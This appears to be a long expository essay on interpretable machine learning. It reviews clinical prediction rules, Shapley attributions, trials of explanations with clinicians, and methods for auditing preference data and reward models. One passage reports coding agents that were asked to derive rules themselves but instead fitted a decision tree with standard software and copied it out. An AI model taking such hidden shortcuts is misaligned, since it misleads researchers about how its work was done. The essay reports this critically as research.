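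A rule can also pass the test and still be dangerous. The asthma rule fitted the pneumonia records, but doctors caught it because it looked absurd.

Using a language model to select plausible rules might remove this warning. AgentScore's review step would probably have discarded the asthma rule, if it had passed the 0.60 test at all. The checklist would then be safer in that respect, but nobody would learn that the records reflected intensive treatment, and other rules affected by the same problem might look reasonable.

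The review step doesn't catch every odd rule either. The heart failure checklist gives a point for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0, so a patient with a value of 6, whose kidneys are failing badly, gets no point from that rule. Perhaps many such patients in the records were already on regular dialysis. If so, the rule would be wrong for someone whose kidneys had just failed.

A language model can also use background knowledge to choose between rules when the data leave the choice open. In the invented hospital where every confused patient came by ambulance, it would probably write "admit the confused", and a doctor would probably approve. That may well be the better rule for a new hospital, but a reader who sees only the finished rule can't tell that the choice came from the language model rather than the records.

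Kumar and colleagues found a related problem when they gave the whole task to general coding agents. They asked for short if-then rules and expected the agents to work these out from the examples. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using a model called Sol installed standard machine-learning software, and in one of those runs it fitted a decision tree and copied out the tree's questions by hand. When the researchers banned this, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. They point out that readers cannot tell from readable rules alone how the rules were found.

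### Rules with a version history

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by keeping every version of the rules. A language model first writes a table of medical expectations and suggested thresholds, then uses it and statistics from the training data to write a first program. In each later round, the language model is given all the earlier versions, a sample of the patients the latest version got wrong, and a sample of those it got wrong because of the last change. It then makes a small edit, such as moving a threshold, and adds a written reason.

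In an example from a critical care database, version 0 flagged about 95% of the patients who had the outcome, but also about 85% of those who didn't. The early edits mainly reduced false alarms, and the program finally selected version 9. A reviewer can compare any two versions line by line and go back to an earlier one if an edit was a mistake.

The selection step compares versions on separate validation patients. It applies performance measures in a fixed order, using each later one only to break ties. If accuracy comes first, a version that correctly classifies 751 of 1,000 patients beats one that correctly classifies 750, even if it misses far more ill patients. A hospital should therefore check the order of the measures as well as the rules.

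The history is most useful when medical practice changes. Doctors used to define sepsis by general signs of inflammation, but newer criteria use signs of organ failure. A hospital that switches may stop recording some measurements and start recording others. Xu and colleagues have the language model revise the old program, removing measurements that are no longer recorded and adding new ones where the evidence supports them. They simulated this change with 1,000 training patients under the old criteria and only 40 under the new. A doctor can read the revised program and see which parts of the old one survived, which would be hard to tell with a retrained neural network.

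The written reasons need more caution than the rules. The software checks that each new version is valid code and that it loads, but it doesn't check the medical argument. The code determines the predictions, so the comment beside it could be wrong without affecting them. A reviewer who approves an edit because the comment sounds convincing hasn't checked the rule itself.

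## Explanations added to an opaque model: what clinicians prefer and what helps them

A clinician who doubts an explanation of a neural network's output cannot check it by reading the network, as a reviewer can check a comment by reading the rule beside it. For models that use tables of data, the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of one output. Most programs calculate these shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

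### Sharing out one prediction

In an invented case, a black box gives a patient a 90% chance of admission, while its average prediction is 20%. The attribution has to divide the gap of 70 percentage points between the patient's low oxygen and age. It starts from what the model predicts, on average, when it has only some of the facts:

| Facts about the patient | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
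| Oxygen only | 50% |
| Age only | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

If oxygen comes first, it adds 30 points and age then adds 40. If age comes first, it adds 10 points and oxygen then adds 60. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, so oxygen gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points and age gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25.

With d features, write v(S) for the average prediction when the model has only the features in the set S. The share of feature i is then

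φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The shares always add up to the whole gap, and a feature that never changes v gets nothing. An exact calculation needs v for 2^d sets, which is about 70 trillion for the 46 factors in the pneumonia records. Programs such as KernelSHAP therefore estimate the shares from a sample of sets.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program has to substitute other values for it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of doing this, and the choice can change the explanation completely. In the invented hospital, where all the confused patients and no others came by ambulance, say a fifth of patients are confused. A model ignores the ambulance and predicts 90% for confused patients and 10% for the rest. Its average prediction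 is 26%, so the explanation for a confused patient has to account for the 64-point difference between 26% and 90%.

| Source of the substitute values | Share for confusion | Share for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | 64 | 0 |
| Patients who match on the known facts | 32 | 32 |

With matched substitutes, arrival by ambulance is enough to infer that the patient was confused, so the ambulance gets half the credit although the model never uses it. Both calculations are correct, but random substitutes show what the model responds to, while matched ones also reflect which facts occur together in the records. A doctor who sees only a bar chart can't tell which method produced it.

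Even an exact attribution may not answer a clinician's question, such as how far the prediction would fall if the patient's oxygen were normal. Oxygen's attribution is 45 points, but in the first example, substituting other patients' oxygen readings lowers the prediction by 60 points, to 30%, and a normal reading might lower it further.

Shapley values divide a prediction among whatever inputs the model has, and the result can be easy to read when those inputs are clinical measurements. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff mostly liked bar charts of Shapley values, although one admitted not knowing what the values were. Another was reassured that the chart showed the most weight on NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as expected. This is evidence that the explanation was plausible, not that it was faithful to the model. Even plausibility is hard to judge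 when the inputs are the words of a long interview.

### Seven formats for one classifier

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, present a system that reads interview transcripts and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. They used 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, collected at 24 sites. The system works in four steps:

1. A program matches the interviewer's questions to 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, and divides the transcript accordingly.
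2. A language model summarises each part in the third person.
3. A smaller language model classifies each summary as high risk or healthy.
4. The majority of these results becomes the label for the whole interview.

The system labelled about 91% of interviews correctly. Calling everyone high risk would be right about 84% of the time, because most participants were high risk.

The standard ways to show Shapley values for text are a bar chart of the most influential words and a heatmap that colours every word. Fong and colleagues consulted clinicians and designed alternatives. They averaged the values within each symptom area to make a simpler bar chart. They also identified the sentence that pushed the prediction most towards high risk. Another language model then turned that sentence and those around it into a short narrative with a quotation from the interview.

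Twenty-eight clinical experts rated each format's interpretability from 1 to 5. Five raters also scored each format from 1 to 7 on how well it fitted the way they would understand symptoms.

| Format | Interpretability, out of 5 (28 raters) | Fit with own reasoning, out of 7 (5 raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Word bar chart | 2.18 | 2.0 |
| Word heatmap | 2.50 | 2.4 |
| Symptom bar chart | 3.71 | 4.2 |
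| Selected sentences | 4.25 | 5.4 |
| One narrative | 4.08 | 5.8 |
| Symptom chart and narrative | 4.32 | 6.0 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 | 6.0 |

The classifier was the same throughout, so only the presentation can explain the differences. Replacing words with symptoms in the bar-only chart raised the larger group's rating by 1.53 points, and adding a narrative raised it by another 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a unit that clinicians think in. The five raters valued the narrative relatively more, with gains of 2.2 points for the change of unit and 1.8 for the narrative, but five people are too few to show how much each change matters.

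The larger group's ratings did not differ significantly among the four formats that included sentences or narratives. A hospital could therefore show selected sentences instead of narratives with almost no loss in ratings. The sentences have the advantage of coming from the classifier's input text, whereas a language model generates the narratives afterwards.

These ratings measure preferences, as did the surveys of nine clinicians about belief paths and five about trees. The questionnaire described the system as "very exciting", which may have encouraged generous answers. Nobody tested whether the raters had understood the predictions, and one rater commented that it was unclear whether the system had used the full transcript or only a summary.

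### Whether a fluent summary stays faithful

The language model that writes CHiRPE's narratives receives an excerpt and a symptom name, with instructions to write a clinician-friendly paragraph. The published instructions do not include the Shapley values. In one example about guilt, the selected sentence describes constant dwelling on past problems. The narrative adds that the person has intense, unexplained guilt at least once a week. A psychiatrist would probably find the weekly guilt more important, but can't tell whether it influenced the classifier.

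Fong and colleagues automatically checked the narratives against the text and found that 6.76% of the statements contradicted it. If such errors occur independently, a report with ten statements has about an even chance of containing at least one. A narrative can also pass this check if it describes the patient accurately but explains the prediction incorrectly.

Some researchers instead compare narratives with the attribution itself. In *How good is my story?* (2024) and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's stated rank and direction from a narrative, and a program compares them with the Shapley values. In the 2024 study, this check caught all 60 narratives that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that people had written carefully, and seven of those eight did contain errors.

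*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that a language model may reverse the direction of a value that seems "counterintuitive". If an attribution for the pneumonia network had correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, a language model might have written that asthma raised it, and the doctor would not have seen the warning.

An explanation in CHiRPE can match the Shapley values and still not explain the final label, which is a majority vote across the 15 parts of an interview. Suppose 11 parts are classified as high risk, and the part about guilt has the largest average Shapley value. If that part had been classified as healthy, ten would still be high risk and the label would be the same. A table of all 15 results would explain the vote exactly, without any change to the classifier, but it was not among the formats the clinicians rated.

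### A language model that adds up its sections

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, go further and make the whole prediction a sum. Their model, CALM, reads each section of a medical note separately and gives it a score for or against death. With M sections,

log odds of death = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_M) / M + b,

where each ℓ is one section's score and b is a constant. Here is an invented note with four sections:

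| Section | Score | Score divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Present illness | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Medical history | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Physical examination | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Allergies | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Constant | | −0.5 |
| **Total** | | **+0.5** |

The model's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. If the examination had been neutral, the total would be 0.8 and the probability 69%. A reader doesn't need to choose substitute values, because each score depends only on its own section and the model calculates the probability directly from the total of the scores.

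The 62% overstates the risk of death, however, because K and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of patients who died and survived, whereas about 10% of the patients in the test data died. Correcting for this lowers the probability to about 16%.

With the largest language model tested, CALM predicted death in hospital less well than ordinary fine-tuning, in which the same model reads the whole note at once. The AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.862 on admission notes divided into eight sections, and from 0.857 to 0.842 on notes first converted into answers to 50 questions. The loss looks larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.532 to 0.496 for the eight-section notes. Training CALM to imitate the ordinary model's probabilities recovered more than half of this loss. Adding terms for pairs of sections was less reliable, and for one of the five language models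 it made every version slightly worse.

The section scores revealed that the model gave patients on room air different risks depending on whether the answer was "Room air" or "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. The scores also showed that the allergies section was among the most influential parts of the admission notes. This might be because patients who are too ill to speak can't report allergies. If so, the section partly measures how ill patients were.

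The model is still opaque within each section. A doctor can see that the section on the present illness raised the predicted risk, but not which sentence did so. Dividing the note into 50 answers gives a more precise explanation but reduces accuracy somewhat. As with the pneumonia curves, the model's designers, rather than clinicians using it, found the faults.

### Biased advice with and without heatmaps

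In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

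The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with predictions from a model. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six and deliberately biased in the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

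| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without any model was 73.0%. Adding heatmaps to biased predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps with these predictions were still clearly less accurate than they had been without a model.

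Some of these heatmaps should have looked wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density is a sign of age. To use this clue, a clinician has to notice the bones, connect them with age and realise that the model is treating age as evidence of pneumonia. A table of factors with a large positive number beside "aged 80 or over" would show this directly. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps, but weaker evidence against explanations in clinical terms.

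### When people could see the whole formula

A readable model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its errors either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with help from a weighted sum. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same prediction.

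In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments in the experiment were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

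The later experiments suggest that the numbers in the formula may have distracted people from noticing that an apartment was unusual. When people estimated each price before seeing the model, those with the clear formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out that the apartments were unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

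These were laypeople with little at stake, so the result may not carry over to doctors. Still, I think it limits what transparency by design can achieve. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern by reviewing a model before anyone used it. Someone using a model on case after case has less time to question it, and has to consider the case as well as the formula. A hospital should therefore have experts review a readable model in advance, and should not expect the model's users to catch what the review missed.

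### What recent trials change

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Shapley values with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Each person saw some cases with explanations and some without. None of the eight kinds of Shapley value made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, also poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. The earlier warning about heatmaps therefore also applies to attributions for tabular data, even though these are easier to read.

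Explanations written by language models have produced more varied results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the model was wrong about two of them. People saw the model's prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

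| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations helped most overall because the model was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other models, written explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. But they would do this by making people follow the model more often, including when it was wrong, and the extra mistakes could include missed cancers.

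The same study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their accuracy without help was 11.5%. The prediction alone raised it by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not significant. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to their expertise.

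That conclusion needs caution, because accuracy that starts at around 11.5% can't fall much. A physician who would have been wrong anyway is no less accurate after copying the model's mistake. Medical students relied on the model more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps. Written explanations also brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

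The order of the steps may matter too. When physicians saw the model's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by 19 percentage points. This fits the apartment experiments, where people did better when they made their own estimate first. But overall accuracy in the final round was about the same for both orders.

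The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans.

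| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step explanations was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that these explanations help physicians detect errors. That seems right in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with a step-by-step explanation as with almost no explanation, so something else must explain the advantage over the plain diagnosis. Part of the reason is probably that GPT-4 was more accurate when it explained its steps. The advantage remained when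 the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but not when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. With an accuracy of 80%, GPT-4 was wrong about only four patients, too few to show how well radiologists detect errors in general.

The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, although one was much more likely to mislead them. Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), similarly found that clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on their decisions. We therefore can't tell from CHiRPE's high ratings whether its narratives would improve diagnoses or only make clinicians more likely to accept its predictions. A trial could test this by including some wrong predictions and comparing the narratives with the selected sentences and with no explanation.

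Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' true diagnoses, with some errors added for realism. A hospital would have to choose without knowing the diagnoses.

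## Choosing between two chatbot answers: principles, features and reward models

Much of the data behind today's chatbots consists of choices recorded without reasons. A person or another AI model reads a question and two possible answers and marks the better one. Developers use these choices to train and rank chatbots. The expert readers here are the people who audit an AI system or write its rules. Before a chatbot learns from the choices, they want to know which qualities make an answer more likely to be chosen.

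*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", which is nonsense. In the first answer, the chatbot apologises for not speaking that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the second, more than twice as long, it asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator, the person who compared the answers, chose the second.

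The annotator's written reasons for this choice were about tone. The first answer seemed "a little snarky", the request for English seemed dismissive, and the second answer was more open to playfulness. An auditor who saw only the choice might conclude instead that the annotator likes detail.

The choice even fits conflicting reasons. Another annotator might have chosen the second answer because it takes the question seriously. If a third answer joked that flurks are notoriously hard to remove, someone who values playfulness would prefer it to the second, and someone who values seriousness would not. More choices would rule out some of these reasons, but if considerate answers also tend to be longer, it will be hard to tell from the data which of the two qualities annotators prefer, as with confusion and arrival by ambulance.

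People dismiss most possible reasons for a choice without noticing. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State has also chosen the name that comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would think that was the reason, but a standard statistical model treats every recorded difference as an equally plausible reason.

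### One number for each answer

The usual model of these choices is a reward model, a large language model adapted to return one number for each answer. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, then

P(the person chooses the second answer) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ is the same function as in POETREE's soft splits.

Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the flurk answers score 1.3 and 2.1. The gap of 0.8 gives the second answer a 69% chance of being chosen, and the penalty for this pair is 0.37. Widening the gap to 2 would raise the chance to 88% and reduce the penalty to 0.13.

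Developers then train a chatbot to give answers that score highly. An auditor who sees a score of 2.1 can't tell whether the chatbot will learn to be considerate or merely long-winded.

### A list of principles

In a method called Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the choices to a list. They look for the list, of at most n principles, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible:

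1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It picks the answer that fits better or marks the principle as irrelevant.
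5. The program discards principles that don't help, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

This ranking favours broad principles. In 100 pairs, a vague principle that applies to all of them and is right on 60 scores 20, while a precise one that applies to 15 and is right on 14 scores 13.

Findeis and colleagues test a finished list by giving it to a language model and counting how many new choices the model reproduces. Language models already agree with most people's choices without a list, so this test is not very informative on ordinary data. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice in one dataset. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list, and 66% of new reversed choices when given a list drawn from 65 reversed choices.

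The list clearly contained information, but perhaps not much detail. The instruction "Choose the less helpful answer" would score well on this test, because the language model would apply its learned concept of helpfulness.

An auditor can still spot a problem from a single principle. In Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, a principle favouring overly long answers applied to 97% of pairs and matched the annotators' choice in 57% of those. The annotators probably weren't trying to reward padding. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well.

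### The same list, different decisions

A list of principles doesn't specify how to choose when they conflict. For the flurk answers, "be concise" favours the first, while "be specific" and "be considerate" favour the second. A majority vote selects the second answer, but giving conciseness priority selects the first.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by comparing several ways of combining the principles, using three datasets and six language-model set-ups. It also tests an improved method that discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones based on where they succeed and fail.

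| How the principles are combined | Choices matched, original method | Choices matched, improved method |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice 73% of the time. So more than a quarter of the decisions depended on something that isn't in the list of principles. The language model's higher accuracy may come partly from its own preferences, which an auditor can't read.

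The improved principles raised agreement to 78% and almost removed the language model's advantage. An auditor could then use the majority vote, which anyone can check by counting, and lose about one percentage point of accuracy. But even the best of these methods gets about a third of the choices wrong, compared with half for random guessing.

The decision tree did worst, although clinicians liked trees in the scan study. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 leaves, which is too many for anyone to read, even though a person can count 29 votes.

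The wording of the principles is also ambiguous. When two language models both marked a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% to 73% of the time. When one model judged the same pairs twice, its judgements matched about 81% of the time. A published list of principles should therefore also name the model that applied it.

### Features that a computer finds first

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between answers and only later uses a language model to describe them in words. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's.

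A sparse autoencoder then breaks this difference into a few parts. It is a small neural network that learns a set of directions and has to rebuild each difference from only a handful of them:

difference ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each z is the amount of that feature in this pair. The sign of z shows which answer has more of the feature. On average, only about four of the 32 z values are nonzero, which encourages each direction to capture one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis.

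The autoencoder never sees which answer people chose. The remaining steps name the features and connect them to the choices:

1. A language model reads five pairs with large amounts of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different examples.
2. Another language model reads 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits each description better. A program keeps the description whose marks correlate best with z, and drops the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.
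3. Logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice when the length of the answers is held constant.

On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the naming test. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, an older way of finding directions in data, only about five passed.

The test is not very demanding, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average correlation was 0.33. A name may describe only part of what a feature measures, as with "well-groomed" in the mug-shot network. Movva and colleagues advise users to treat names as a starting point and to read examples.

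With invented features and weights, the flurk choice might look like this:

| Feature | Amount (second answer minus first) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific about what is unclear | 1.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Considerate tone | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Chatbot describes itself | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.8** |

The prediction is 69%, the same as the reward model's. But the auditor can now see that the prediction would have dropped to 57% if the answers had been equally considerate.

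Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Their improvement over guessing was therefore about two thirds of the reward model's. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, since embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

### What people's choices reward

The features showed large differences between datasets. LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena. The other datasets in this table come from paid annotators or Reddit votes.

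| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

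Developers often mix datasets, so a chatbot may learn from one group that rewards refusing a harmful request and another that punishes it.

The sustainability result shows why an auditor should read the examples as well as the table. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Like the asthma rule, the pattern is correct for the data but could do harm elsewhere, because a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

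An average can also hide disagreement between people. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

The best evidence that the features are useful comes from changing the data. The researchers found the LMArena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request, and reversed up to 1,000 of the choices. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. After the change it scored 46.2%, with no loss on the benchmark's other tests. This shows that the feature found the examples responsible for much of the unsafe behaviour, though it doesn't prove why people had voted against refusals. Reversing the choices also overruled the voters, but a readable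 feature at least lets the people who write the rules make that decision openly.

Two further checks provide weaker evidence. In the first, three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful, but did not have to predict anything with them. The second compared the features with reasons that some annotators had written. In 60% of cases, a reason matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. This result supports the features' names more than their weights, because the autoencoder finds a pair's features without knowing which answer won.

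### When a language model chooses

Developers increasingly use language models to compare chatbot answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected judgments from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 answer pairs that people had also judged.

The researchers could name 18 of the 32 features from a sparse autoencoder, and the features predicted the models' choices with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.66. Neural networks trained directly on the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but the researchers could name at most six of the 32 features extracted from them. The more readable method therefore predicted the choices less well, although the comparison isn't quite equal because the neural networks also received the question.

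The named features still showed where models and people differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 favoured answers that fulfil harmful requests about six percentage points less than people did. All three models preferred concrete structures and measurable processes to flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people slightly preferred flexibility and uncertainty.

The differences were larger for legal questions on Reddit. GPT-5.1 favoured answers that recommended formal procedures over self-help measures such as lawsuits or surveillance equipment, by about 16 points more than Reddit users did. But on the Reddit data it agreed with users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. One reason may be that users voted for automated replies with links to other resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured those replies. Agreement this low could also mean that the labels were reversed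 by mistake, so an auditor should check them before drawing conclusions about legal advice.

### A reward model built from features

The methods so far describe choices from the outside. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the reward model, so that the features produce the score:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

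They first train the autoencoder on a language model's internal activity halfway through its layers. They then discard the later layers, keep the autoencoder fixed, and use people's choices to train the earlier layers and the weights.

This version did not lose accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a similar conventional reward model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

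The weights are also easy to change. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of safe answers to risky questions rose, while other answers' scores hardly changed. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, because the weight determines part of the score.

The feature names are less convincing. GPT-4o labelled one feature "ethical considerations", but a routine offer to answer further questions also activates it. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", responds to a mild joke about sausages. An auditor who relies on these names could wrongly conclude that an answer gained points for ethics when it had only ended politely.

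The sum is also long, since the best version has 65,536 features, with 192 active for each answer. The layers that turn an answer into features remain a black box, like the network that set the weights for donor livers.

### Asking people for their reasons

Annotators' choices alone don't reveal their reasons, so Bell and colleagues propose collecting those too. In their method, a language model rewrites the annotators' explanations as general principles, a program groups similar principles, and a language model summarises each group. The program then scores each summary by how well it predicts the annotators' choices.

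The final list of principles takes five from ordinary choices between chatbot answers and five from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. The survey helps because ordinary choices rarely produce rules about safety, since chatbots already behave safely in most conversations.

Fifty-one people compared this list with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, and 41 preferred this list for their own use. Forty-three found it better grounded in morality, two chose the other list, and six saw no difference. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either source.

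This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the annotators' reasons, because half of the new list came from the survey. Participants who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness all preferred the new list, and those subjects were far more common in the survey than in the annotators' explanations. The result may mostly show that people want a constitution to mention ethics.

Stated reasons can rule out a wrong guess, as they did for the flurk answers, but they can't guarantee the right one. Hoffman's judges and the London magistrates gave accounts of their decisions that didn't always match the fitted models, and the same may be true of annotators. The language model can also distort an explanation when rewriting it. Bell and colleagues accept that several lists may still fit equally well, and want the people affected to discuss and approve any list before developers use it.

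Wojtowicz and colleagues tested more directly whether people's reasons improve predictions. In two experiments, 899 people made 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. A language model had named ten dimensions for each type of choice, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". After each choice, some participants saw three reasons that the system had inferred. One group could keep or remove each reason, and another could change its strength.

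| Change to the model | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Participants also keep or remove reasons | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Participants also change the strength of reasons | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The named dimensions predicted about as well as the same number of principal components, or better, so naming them did not reduce accuracy. People's corrections helped in three of the four groups, and most when the system had seen only a few choices.

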